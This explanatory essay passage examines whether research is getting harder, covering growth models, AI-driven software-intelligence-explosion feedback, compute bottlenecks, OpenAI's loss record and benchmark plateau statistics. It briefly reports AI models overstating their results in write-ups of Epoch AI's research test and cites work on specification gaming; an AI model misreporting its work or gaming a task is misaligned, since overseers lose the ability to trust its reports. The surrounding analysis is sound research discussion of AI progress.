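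Data from steady growth also can't identify $\lambda$ and $\beta$ separately, because only their ratio appears in the formula. The US figures fit $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1.5$ as well as they fit $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 3$. With the first pair, percentage improvements get harder more slowly, and researchers duplicate more of each other's work. If effort stopped growing, the growth rate would take 44 years to halve instead of 22, but a sudden doubling of effort would raise the growth rate by only 41% instead of 100%. Any forecast in which AI suddenly increases research effort therefore depends on the separate values of $\lambda$ and $\beta$, not just their ratio.

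If all researchers are human, research effort can't grow faster than the population forever. Jones estimates that population growth accounts for only about 20% of US growth since 1950, and that more than 80% came from better education, better use of people's talents and a rising share of the world's population in research. All of these have limits, so growth could slow markedly. But many talented people in China and India, and many women everywhere, have never had the chance to do research, and AI may be able to replace some researchers. Whether growth slows therefore depends on how fast research effort can grow as well as on $\beta$.

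### More to learn first

Research productivity could also fall without any shortage of good ideas. In 2009 the economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones, whose model is described above) proposed that the cause is a growing burden of knowledge. Researchers have to learn what others have found before they can add to it. As knowledge accumulates, they must either train for longer or specialise in a narrower field and rely on colleagues who know the rest.

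If this is right, inventors should be older when they make their first invention, and teams should be larger. Benjamin Jones found both trends in data on inventors. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) points out that his 2009 study did not empirically link these trends to total economic output. Because of this, they do not show how much of the fall in research productivity the burden explains.

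Depletion and a heavier burden of knowledge look the same in the equation because both raise $\beta$. But depletion makes the next idea harder for everyone, while a heavier burden of knowledge may leave it easy for someone who already knows the right things, as with Yuen's problem about quantum games, which needed techniques from two fields. Each new generation of people has to learn the material again, whereas a company that has trained one AI model can run as many copies of it as it can afford.

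### Weaker researchers

Another possibility is that the average researcher has become less able. The share of the US labour force in research has tripled since the 1960s, and the sorting effect could apply to researchers as well as problems. If the people best suited to research were the first to choose it, those who joined later would lower the average.

In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) estimate that the average ability of US researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. They infer ability from earnings. People who left research for other graduate jobs had earned less than the researchers who stayed, which suggests that researchers on the borderline are less able than average. In their model, the main cause of the fall was the expansion of college education. The share of graduates who became researchers declined, which raised average ability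 slightly.

Correcting for a fall in researchers' average ability lowers the estimate of $\beta$. Suppose the number of researchers rises fourfold, which is two doublings, while their average ability halves. Effective effort then doubles only once. The same technological progress has taken half as many doublings of effort, so the estimate of $\beta$ is half as large. Long-run growth is proportional to $1/\beta$, so the growth forecast doubles. Ekerdt and Wu calculate that correcting for ability multiplies the forecast by 1.85, which would be equivalent to reducing a $\beta$ of 3 to about 1.6.

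This part of the decline is temporary, because average ability stops falling once the share of people in research stops rising. Falling average ability also leaves much of the decline unexplained. Ekerdt and Wu write that ideas and researchers are both getting harder to find.

The 49% figure is uncertain. Earnings reflect more than ability, and the survey that identifies researchers by what they do at work includes their earnings only from 1992 on, so the estimate for earlier decades relies on extrapolation. But some evidence doesn't depend on earnings. In an appendix from July 2026, Ekerdt and Wu compare the scores of two groups of Americans on the same aptitude test, one group surveyed from 1979 and the other from 1997. Those who became scientists and engineers had lower and more varied scores in the later group, while the scores of other workers showed no such change.

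Patent data point in the same direction. After adjusting for the year of each patent, Ekerdt and Wu found that inventors who got their first patent in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s. They compared only the first ten years of each career, so that older inventors wouldn't benefit from their longer experience. But the burden of knowledge could produce the same result. If it now takes longer to become a good inventor, equally able people will do less in their first ten years.

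### Harder to find ideas, or to turn them into growth?

Inferring $\beta$ from economic growth requires assuming that ideas turn into growth at a constant rate. Fort and colleagues question this assumption and measure separately how research produces ideas and how ideas produce growth. They use patents as a proxy for ideas and match them to US Census records of private firms from 1977 to 2021.

Firm data show that research spending has risen threefold since 1977, while growth in sales per worker has stayed roughly flat. But the number of patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017. A 10% increase in a firm's research spending was associated with about 2.5% more patents at the start of the period and about 4.7% more by the end. These correlations within firms don't prove that the extra spending caused the extra patents.

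Earlier economists had found patents per dollar falling. Fort and colleagues find the same fall when they look only at firms listed on the stock market, whose share of patents dropped from 63% to 55%. Studies limited to manufacturing miss even more invention. In the 1970s manufacturers had 73% of the breakthrough patents, those unlike earlier patents but similar to many later ones. Their share has since dropped to 12%, as firms in information and professional services took over. Researchers who followed the same kinds of firms for forty years would therefore have seen a decline partly because invention moved to other kinds of firms.

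The second step, from ideas to growth, did not weaken either. Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this relationship was strongest in the most recent years. Instead, the growth that firms' own patents don't explain declined, especially after 2002. Changes in regulation or competition could be responsible, or firms may now benefit less from each other's ideas.

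This is a serious challenge to a $\beta$ of 3, but it doesn't show that $\beta$ is zero. Suppose the total stock of patents doubles, and a dollar of research now yields 40% more patents than before. As a share of the doubled stock, that yield is only 0.7 times what it was (1.4 divided by 2). Research productivity, as Nicholas Bloom and colleagues define it, has therefore fallen by 30%, even though patents per dollar have risen. In the equation, this happens when $\beta$ is about 0.5. With $\lambda$ at 1, absolute output per researcher rises whenever $\beta$ is below 1.

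If each patent instead raises productivity by a fixed *percentage*, a constant number of patents per dollar would mean $\beta$ is zero. The regressions by Fort and colleagues relate a firm's growth to the percentage increase in its patent stock, which fits the first interpretation better. On that reading, their results are compatible with ideas getting harder to find as they did for chips, but not as fast as the economy-wide figures suggest.

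Patents are also an imperfect measure of ideas. Many inventions are never patented, and firms can change how readily they file for patents. If patents had become worth less, their link with growth should have weakened, and it didn't. But Fort and colleagues acknowledge that unpatented ideas may matter more for growth and may be getting harder to find.

### Are papers becoming less disruptive?

Researchers also dispute whether discoveries have become less important. In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk examined 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents using the CD index, which is based on the idea that a disruptive paper makes earlier work obsolete, so later authors cite it without citing the papers it built on.

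To calculate the index for a paper, take all the papers from the next five years that cite it, any of its references, or both. Let $a$ be the number that cite only the paper, $b$ the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and $c$ the number that cite only its references. Then

$$CD = \frac{a-b}{a+b+c}.$$

The index runs from −1 to 1. For example, it is 0.1 when $a = 4$, $b = 3$ and $c = 3$. Park, Leahey and Funk found that the average index for papers fell by more than 90% in every broad field between 1945 and 2010.

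In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst and colleagues (2024) attribute most of this fall to gaps in the databases. If a database has no references for a paper, no later paper can be recorded as citing those references, so $b$ and $c$ are zero and the index takes its maximum value of 1. Such gaps are more common for older papers.

A small share of these entries is enough to distort the average. Suppose papers with complete records always average 0.05, and references are missing for 30% of papers in an early year and 2% in a later one. The overall average falls by 79%, from 0.335 to 0.069, although papers have become no less disruptive.

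Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that a statistically significant decline remains when these entries are left out. This is stronger evidence that the index fell than that it fell by as much as first reported. Reference lists have also grown longer, which makes later authors more likely to cite one of a paper's references and so lowers the index even if the paper is no less disruptive.

Even a real decline in average disruptiveness would not show that important discoveries had become rarer. Park, Leahey and Funk found that the *number* of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed roughly constant over the decades, and the average fell because the number of other papers grew enormously. Missing references could have distorted the count of highly disruptive work too. If that count is right, science has kept producing major advances at about the same rate, with far more papers published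 for each one.

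## AI research on AI: does the next advance cost more?

In most fields, companies and governments have made up for falling research productivity by adding researchers. AI companies may have another option, because their product can do research. How much this helps depends on how fast AI software becomes more efficient. Software is twice as efficient if it reaches the same performance with half the computing power.

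### The feedback condition

The growth model for chips and the wider economy applies here too. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI software and $R$ the research effort, so that $A$ grows at the rate $R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$. Suppose that AI does all the research and that the number of chips stays fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so $R$ rises in step with $A$. With both starting at 1,

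$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = A^{\lambda}A^{-\beta} = A^{\lambda-\beta}.$$

Growth speeds up if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$ and slows down if it is smaller. Forethought's r is the ratio $\lambda/\beta$, so the threshold is 1.

Each doubling of efficiency takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before. The table assumes that $\lambda$ is 0.6 and that the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

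| β | r | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten | Extra effort for each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.9 months | 28 months | 62% |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 3.2 months | 45 months | 87% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 6 months | 60 months | 100% |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 15 months | 100 months | 122% |

The last column measures the working time of AI researchers, and it is positive in every row. When r is 2, each doubling takes 62% more work than the last but less calendar time, because twice as many AI researchers are working on it. Some of the extra work is duplication, and the rest comes from depletion. Even if $\beta$ were zero, each doubling would take 32% more work, because researchers would increasingly duplicate each other's work.

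An r slightly above 1 speeds up progress only modestly. At 1.2, ten doublings take 45 months instead of the 60 they would take at a steady pace. The time also depends on the separate values of $\lambda$ and $\beta$. If they were 0.3 and 0.25, r would still be 1.2, but ten doublings would take 52 months.

At the other extreme, an r of 2 implies infinitely many doublings within 32 months, which is impossible. $\beta$ would have to rise before then, because software efficiency has a limit.

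Chips had an r of about 5 on the figures for the four decades after 1971, but their progress did not keep speeding up, because people were still needed to design each new generation. The condition that r exceed 1 applies only to the extent that AI does the research. If people still did so much of the research that effort rose only with the square root of $A$, r would have to exceed 2 for progress to speed up.

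### Estimates of r

When efficiency and effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes this as a common way to estimate r. We can't estimate $\lambda$ and $\beta$ separately from past data, but their ratio is enough to tell whether progress would speed up.

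Epoch AI's *Do the returns to software R&D point towards a singularity?* (2024) applied this approach to several kinds of software. In computer vision, each doubling of research effort came with about 1.4 doublings of efficiency. For the chess program Stockfish, the figure was about 0.8. The estimates fall on opposite sides of 1, and neither is for language models.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* drew on the computer vision figure and settled on a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. With that range and its other assumptions, it estimated about a 60% chance that AI would fit more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. Eth and Davidson likewise concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. These are judgments about a range that includes both a rapid acceleration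 and a slowdown.

For language models, people know more about the growth of efficiency than about the growth of effort. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates. Epoch AI found that the computing power needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, which makes software 2.8 times as efficient each year. Gundlach and colleagues put the figure at about 3, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4. If efficiency triples every year, then

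$$r = \frac{\ln 3}{\ln(\text{yearly growth factor of effort})}.$$

That gives 1.6 if effort doubles every year, 1 if it triples and 0.8 if it quadruples. AI companies have expanded their staff and computing power so fast that any of these is possible.

Past data also come from a period when companies had a growing number of chips for experiments. If some of the gains came from the extra chips, r would be lower once the number of chips stopped growing. But as AI systems that do research improve, they become more capable as well as cheaper to run, so research effort may rise faster than efficiency.

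Some improvements help mainly in large training runs, which also inflates estimates of r. Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of a model at a time. It might make a small run 1.1 times as efficient, but make a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. Someone who measured the gain after years of growth in training runs would credit the researchers with the full factor of 4, although most of it would not have appeared if the stock of chips had stayed fixed.

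Davidson thinks the error is small in practice, because companies probably compare each new model with one from a few months or a year before. In another invented example, a company uses three times as much computing power in 2026 as in 2025 and gets a model that the 2025 methods could have matched only with ten times the 2025 amount. The new methods appear to be 10/3, or about 3.3, times as efficient as the old, but at 2025 scale they are only 2.5 times as efficient.

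That correction is modest, but r may not be far above 1. The logarithm of 2.5 is 24% smaller than that of 3.3, so the correction would lower an estimate of 1.2 to 0.91, changing the forecast from acceleration to slowdown. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the data that would show how large the effect is.

### Is the data running out?

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) studied which improvements had made training more efficient. They took a published model design and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs 3.7 times.

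The two gains were mostly independent, so together they multiply to a factor of about 44, or a little less than a doubling each year. A threefold gain each year would have produced a total of over 700. The small size of the models could explain much of the gap. Patel and Han point out that the main benefit of newer designs was to make very large training runs possible, which can't be measured in a small run.

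Depletion in AI research is most likely to occur in data. In 2019 the standard public collection held about 9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), taken from pages that Reddit users had recommended. Later collections drew on the whole internet and used trained filters to pick the most useful pages. Researchers can't repeat the expansion from a small part of the internet to all of it, and filtering can improve a fixed collection only so much.

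Companies now also train on model-written text, but Patel and Han did not test how far this can replace new human text. They say they have no active reason to expect a stall. They also think their results may exaggerate the value of careful filtering for the largest models, which can train on a lot of mediocre text without harm. Research on choosing data suits AI, since it can train many small models on different mixtures and see which does best.

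### Experiments need chips

The most serious objection to the feedback condition is that AI research requires chips as well as researchers. Researchers have to train models to test an idea for a better training method, and a million AI researchers sharing the same chips would spend most of their time waiting to use them.

Economists describe this with the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Let $L$ be research labour and $C$ the computing power for experiments, both starting at 1. If they matter equally at the start,

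$$R = \left(\tfrac12 L^{\rho} + \tfrac12 C^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},$$

and the elasticity is $1/(1-\rho)$. When it is above 1, labour can replace chips without limit. When it is below 1, a fixed number of chips sets a ceiling on effort, however many researchers there are.

| Elasticity | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 4.6 | about 330 | none |
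| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Its first model gave an elasticity of about 2.6, which means a shortage of chips would hardly hold AI researchers back. Its second model assumed that useful experiments have to be close in size to the largest training runs, which grew enormously over the decade. That model gave an elasticity of about zero, which means extra AI researchers would achieve nothing without extra chips. The same data can therefore support either the top or the bottom row of the table, depending on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones.

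Davidson argued in 2025 that chips would be less of a constraint than such ceilings suggest. Capable researchers can design smaller experiments and abandon hopeless ones early. More efficient software also reduces the computing power needed to train a model to a given level, so the same chips can run more experiments. If $C$ in the equation counts experiments instead of chips, it rises along with $A$, and the ceiling rises too.

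This answer works for experiments that aim at a given level of performance, but not for those that must use a given amount of computing power, such as tests of whether a method works in the largest runs. The improvements in Davidson's own example need such tests because they are worth little in small runs. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* adds that AI research may also need data from real-world experiments, and that other bottlenecks may become apparent only once AI has removed the present ones.

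### What OpenAI's loss record measures

In November 2026 OpenAI released a record of its own progress since 2022. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the best way to follow AI's progress is to track how well models predict text.

Companies train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous quantity of text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as programming, and the training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Pretraining loss measures only the first stage. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, one looks up the probability $p_i$ that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms:

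$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i.$$

A lower loss means better prediction. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-0.99}$, or 37%, for the correct token. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values:

| Model or range | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
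| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

Pachocki also wrote that pretraining research could conceivably see an avalanche of advances like the one in mathematics as soon as 2027.

### Seven times faster

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models on the same material from OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

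Scaling laws would lead one to expect the opposite. These are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that relate loss to computing power. A common form is

$$\text{loss} = E + kC^{-\alpha},$$

where $E$ is a floor that no model can get below, and $k$ and $\alpha$ are constants. Here $C$ stands for *effective* computing power, the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If $C$ grows by the same factor every year, the distance to the floor shrinks by the same percentage every year, so each year's fall is smaller than the last.

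The yearly fall can become seven times as large only if the logarithm of $C$ grows at least seven times as fast. If effective computing power had been doubling every year, it would now have to grow at least 128-fold ($2^7$) every year, or about 38-fold over the nine months from February to November.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests where such a factor could have come from without any help from AI researchers. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. After that, the company could use the computing power that it had not been able to put to work before. If research makes software three times as efficient every year, a two-year backlog is worth a factor of 9, and training runs about four times as large would supply the rest. This is rough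 arithmetic on an assumed starting rate, but it shows that a backlog is big enough to explain the break.

The rest of the record fits this account. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 was barely better at prediction than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. The slow line therefore averages over a long period of little improvement. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the model with a loss of 0.76, which existed by September 2026, loss fell by about 0.04 a year. That is twice the slope of the slow line, a much smaller change than a factor of seven.

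The measurements may also be unreliable. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had little text to test on. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new method produces 10% fewer tokens from the same text, a model that predicts the text equally well has an 11% higher loss per token, enough to turn 0.91 into 1.01. Unless the figures were corrected for this, the apparent standstill could hide some progress. But this can't explain the fall in 2026 if the later models all split text the same way.

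The loss record alone can't show whether pretraining research became more productive, because it doesn't include the effort that went into lowering the loss. Raschka would like to see the same chart with computing power on the horizontal axis, but that would still leave out the researchers' work.

### Progress that loss leaves out

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI kept making progress by putting its effort into reinforcement learning, whose effects pretraining loss doesn't measure. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with about the same loss. On a combined measure of capability, GPT-4o scores 127 and o3 scores 149, and much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents a curve for Anthropic's models, whose loss has also fallen over time. Kaplan,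 too, considers the omission of reinforcement learning a drawback of using loss to set limits on AI development.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* studies models that anyone can download. Among those with equal loss, capability rose 52% as fast as it did for the best such models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%), so about half of the progress came from something other than better prediction. The figure may be different for the leading companies' private models.

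The three-year standstill is therefore a poor example of depletion. In 2025 researchers were still finding easy improvements in another area, but someone watching only pretraining loss could have concluded that none were left.

Reinforcement learning also complicates the claim that AI is already speeding up AI research. Overall capability began to rise faster in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that this coincided with heavier use of reinforcement learning and with models that spend more computing power on each answer. Three of the four measures it used showed the acceleration. On the fourth, which did not, models had only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training had not focused on.

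nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of posts, observes that the 2024 acceleration was confined to OpenAI. Anthropic's models had a similar one, roughly a doubling of speed, only in late 2025. Many people credit the second to AI agents that help with research, but nobody explained the first in that way, because agents were not good enough in 2024. A simpler explanation for both is that each company sped up once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning.

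That argument doesn't cover the 2026 break in OpenAI's loss, because that loss measures models before reinforcement learning. Besides help from AI, the main possible explanation for the break is the backlog.

### Tests of AI as a researcher

Researchers can directly test whether AI can supply the effort in the feedback equation. In October 2026 Epoch AI published one such test, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but still fell short of the human method, even with prior knowledge of it.

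The result shows a real weakness, although the comparison is hard on the models. Researchers published the human method because it worked, and the comparison leaves out the many ideas that failed in the same period. A typical researcher with the same budget might also have achieved only a fraction of the gain. The test would measure the gap better if several people who had never seen the method tried the same task.

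*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended research tasks that test the choice of experiments. The model designs each experiment, the same coding agent always runs it, and the model draws the conclusions, so a model gains nothing from being a better programmer. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task. Models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

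Researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by using less computing power. Needing 2.3 times less to reach the same conclusion is equivalent, for that task, to having 2.3 times as many chips. If this efficiency doubled every three months, it would grow 16-fold in a year, far more than any company can expand its hardware. The trend covers only about a year, though, and it has to end, because even a perfectly chosen experiment takes some computing power.

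The two tests measure different skills. *TasteVal* gives the model a research question, and the model has to find the route to an answer that uses the fewest resources. In Epoch AI's test, models had to come up with an idea nobody had described to them. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found a similar division. Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results.

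AI may be excellent at finding the easier advances in AI research and still miss the harder ones, as in Cunningham and Shetty's model. But it is becoming able to find harder ones. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 improved an existing program, mostly by shortening the training from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. Claude Fable improved a more advanced program that the other two models couldn't improve.

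### Measuring depletion

Depletion in AI research would mean that each unit of progress takes more effort. Slower progress alone is not evidence of depletion. With chips, progress stayed steady while research productivity fell, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose a company with 1,000 researchers triples its software's efficiency in a year, then cuts its staff to 500 and only doubles efficiency the next year. Progress has slowed, but research productivity has risen by about a quarter.

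Any finite value of r implies some depletion, because $\beta$ is then above zero. With r at 1.2, each doubling of efficiency raises the effort needed for the same growth rate by 78%, but it also doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. Disagreements about r are therefore mostly about whether AI labour can grow faster than the effort required.

Research effort has become harder to measure. Anthropic reported that its staff add eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, on standard economic assumptions, this means coding agents alone have more than doubled what each researcher there can do. If so, a company with the same number of staff as before has doubled its research effort, and progress would have to double too for research productivity to stay level.

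OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how much its researchers use AI agents, compared with the cost of human labour, and counts lines of code changed and experiments run among the outputs. Both count as effort when the question is whether advances are getting harder to make. A laboratory that runs ten times as many experiments as before to get the same improvement is a tenth as productive per experiment, even though its activity has increased.

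Public contests offer a cleaner record of progress. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight chips in the least time. Between May 2024 and March 2026, they set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Early records mostly used techniques from published research, while later ones more often needed new inventions, as we would expect if ready-made ideas were running out. But deep ideas appeared both early and late, and nobody logged the hours or failed attempts, so we don't know how much effort each record took.

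Researchers could fill that gap by giving one copy of an AI model the program behind the tenth record and another copy the program behind the seventieth, with the same budget, and comparing how much each copy speeds up the training. Because the solver and the budget would be the same, a smaller percentage gain from the later program would directly measure depletion. The main obstacle is that the records are public, so the model may have memorized the sixty improvements that followed the tenth and would not have to find them.

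## How to tell a plateau from a long tail of hard cases

In October 2025 AI seemed to be nearing a plateau on FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred very hard mathematics problems with known answers. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) describes running OpenAI's GPT-5 32 times on 290 of the problems. GPT-5 solved 29% of them in one run and 46% across all 32, and each doubling of the number of runs added less than the last. Across every run of every model Epoch AI had on file, AI had solved 57% at least once. Epoch AI guessed that these models would solve less than 70% no matter how many times they were run.

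Five tests help show whether a curve like this has really levelled off. They are best done in order, because a faulty answer key, for example, would invalidate all the later results.

### Test 1: Are the remaining problems solvable and correctly checked?

Impossible problems and faulty graders make every solver's scores level off, as on SWE-bench Verified. In 2025 Epoch AI allowed for errors in 10% of the FrontierMath problems and concluded that another 20% were probably beyond the models of the time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that by May 2026 an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems, and that Epoch AI believed most of the flags were right.

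If a third of the 290 problems had no answer that the grader would accept, the highest possible score was 67%, about where Epoch AI expected the models to stop. Faulty problems could therefore account for the whole ceiling, but the review also covered the harder Tier 4, and models may have passed some of the flagged problems anyway.

Faulty problems accumulate among the unsolved ones, so checks for faults should focus there. If an expert checks 30 randomly chosen unsolved problems and finds no faults, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of the unsolved problems are faulty. For open problems, one can only estimate how many are unsolvable and ask whether the solver has stalled well before solving the rest.

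### Test 2: Do solutions keep coming as the budget doubles?

A plot of problems solved should use the logarithm of the budget, because a long tail looks flat on a linear scale. If each doubling of the budget solves about as many new problems as the last, that indicates a long tail, while a flat line indicates a plateau.

A finite list of problems can't yield the same number of solutions per doubling forever, so over many doublings it is better to look at the *share* of the remaining problems that each doubling solves. The table gives this share for GPT-5 and for ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that could also search the web.

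| Runs | GPT-5: problems solved | Share of remaining problems solved by the last doubling | ChatGPT Agent: problems solved | Share of remaining problems solved by the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | – | 80 | – |
| 2 | 101 | 7.8% | 99 | 9.0% |
| 4 | 114 | 6.9% | 117 | 9.4% |
| 8 | 123 | 5.1% | 130 | 7.5% |
| 16 | 130 | 4.2% | 142 | 7.5% |
| 32 | 134 | 2.5% | not run | – |

GPT-5's share fell by two-thirds, which points to a plateau. If each further doubling brought 70% of the previous gain, GPT-5 would level off at about 143 problems, or 49%. ChatGPT Agent's share hardly fell, which looks more like a long tail, although four doublings are limited evidence. Both systems attempted the same problems, so GPT-5's apparent limit was at least partly due to the model itself. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other model had solved, and Epoch AI thinks web search was the reason.

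A larger budget can mean more attempts or longer ones, and a solver may improve with one but not the other, so it is best to vary them separately.

### Test 3: How often does the solver succeed on each problem?

The total number of solved problems leaves out how often a model solves each one. A problem it solves in 30 of 32 runs counts the same as one it solves only once.

Suppose a solver has probability $p$ of solving a given problem in one attempt, and that attempts are independent. After $k$ attempts the problem is still unsolved with probability $(1-p)^k$. For a whole list, the expected unsolved share is the average of this over all problems:

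$$U(k) = \text{average of } (1-p)^k.$$

If a model has a fixed chance $p$ of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of failing every time falls exponentially with the number of attempts, $k$. When $p$ is 10%, the chance of failure is 35% after ten attempts and 0.003% after a hundred. But researchers had found that a model's average failure rate across a whole benchmark falls much more slowly, roughly as a power of $k$. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained the difference in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, using data from the Pythia models, a family of open language models, on 128 mathematics problems. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially, but many problems had a very small $p$, and these accounted for most of the average failure rate once the easier ones had been solved.

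The number of such problems determines how fast the average falls. Suppose that near zero the density of $p$ across the list is $Cp^{b-1}$, where $C$ and $b$ are positive constants. For small $p$, $(1-p)^k$ is close to $e^{-pk}$, so for large $k$

$$U(k) \approx \int_0^\infty C p^{b-1} e^{-pk}\,dp = C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b},$$

where $\Gamma(b)$ is a constant that depends only on $b$. After $k$ attempts, most of the problems left are ones with $p$ below about $1/k$, and the share of the list with such a low $p$ is proportional to $k^{-b}$. A smaller $b$ means more problems crowded near zero and a longer tail. (The gamma distribution has this form too, with $b$ equal to $m^2/v$.) Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions, that a power law in $k$ requires a density of this form near zero.

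If the solver has no chance on some problems ($p = 0$), the unsolved share can't fall below their share of the list, but it may take a huge number of attempts to see this. For example, one list might have an unsolved share of $0.8 \times k^{-0.3}$ after $k$ attempts per problem. On another, the solver might have a 39% chance per attempt on 47% of the problems, a 5% chance on 33%, and no chance on the other 20%.

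| Attempts per problem | Unsolved on the long-tail list | Unsolved on the list with impossible problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 40% | 40% |
| 100 | 20% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 20% |

The two curves stay within about 2.5 percentage points of each other for the first 100 attempts, a difference of two or three problems on a list of 100. The difference becomes plain only somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. If 20 problems on such a list are still unsolved after 100 attempts, going to 1,000 takes 18,000 more attempts in total, which would cost up to $5.4 million at the $300 limit Epoch AI set for Erdős problems.

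There is a cheaper way to distinguish the lists, which is to count the problems that the solver has solved *exactly once*. The expected share of these after $k$ attempts is

$$k\,[\,U(k-1) - U(k)\,],$$

which for the long-tail list is about $b \times U(k)$. After 100 attempts that comes to 0.3 × 20%, or 6% of the list. On the other list it is 1%. A solver with a long tail ahead of it will have many problems that it solved only once or twice, and others just as hard that it happened to miss. On a plateau there is a gap between the problems it solves fairly regularly and those it never solves.

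The same count can be used to estimate how many more problems another round would solve. If the solver has made $k$ attempts at every problem and solved $N_1$ of them exactly once, one more attempt at each should solve about $N_1/k$ more. Astra solved two of Bloom's problems exactly once, each in three attempts. If three attempts were typical of the list, the expected number of new solutions from another round would have been about two-thirds. This estimate is rough because the attempts varied in number and budget.

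Repeated failure on a few problems is weaker evidence of a plateau than it looks. Epoch AI picked ten of the 125 FrontierMath problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, for a total of 132. It solved none. But if GPT-5 could have solved a quarter of the 125 with 100 more attempts, a random sample of ten would still have included none of those about 6% of the time. Even 132 failures on a problem don't show that GPT-5 can't solve it. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will succeed about once in 1,000 attempts and need about 710 attempts for an even chance of solving the problem.

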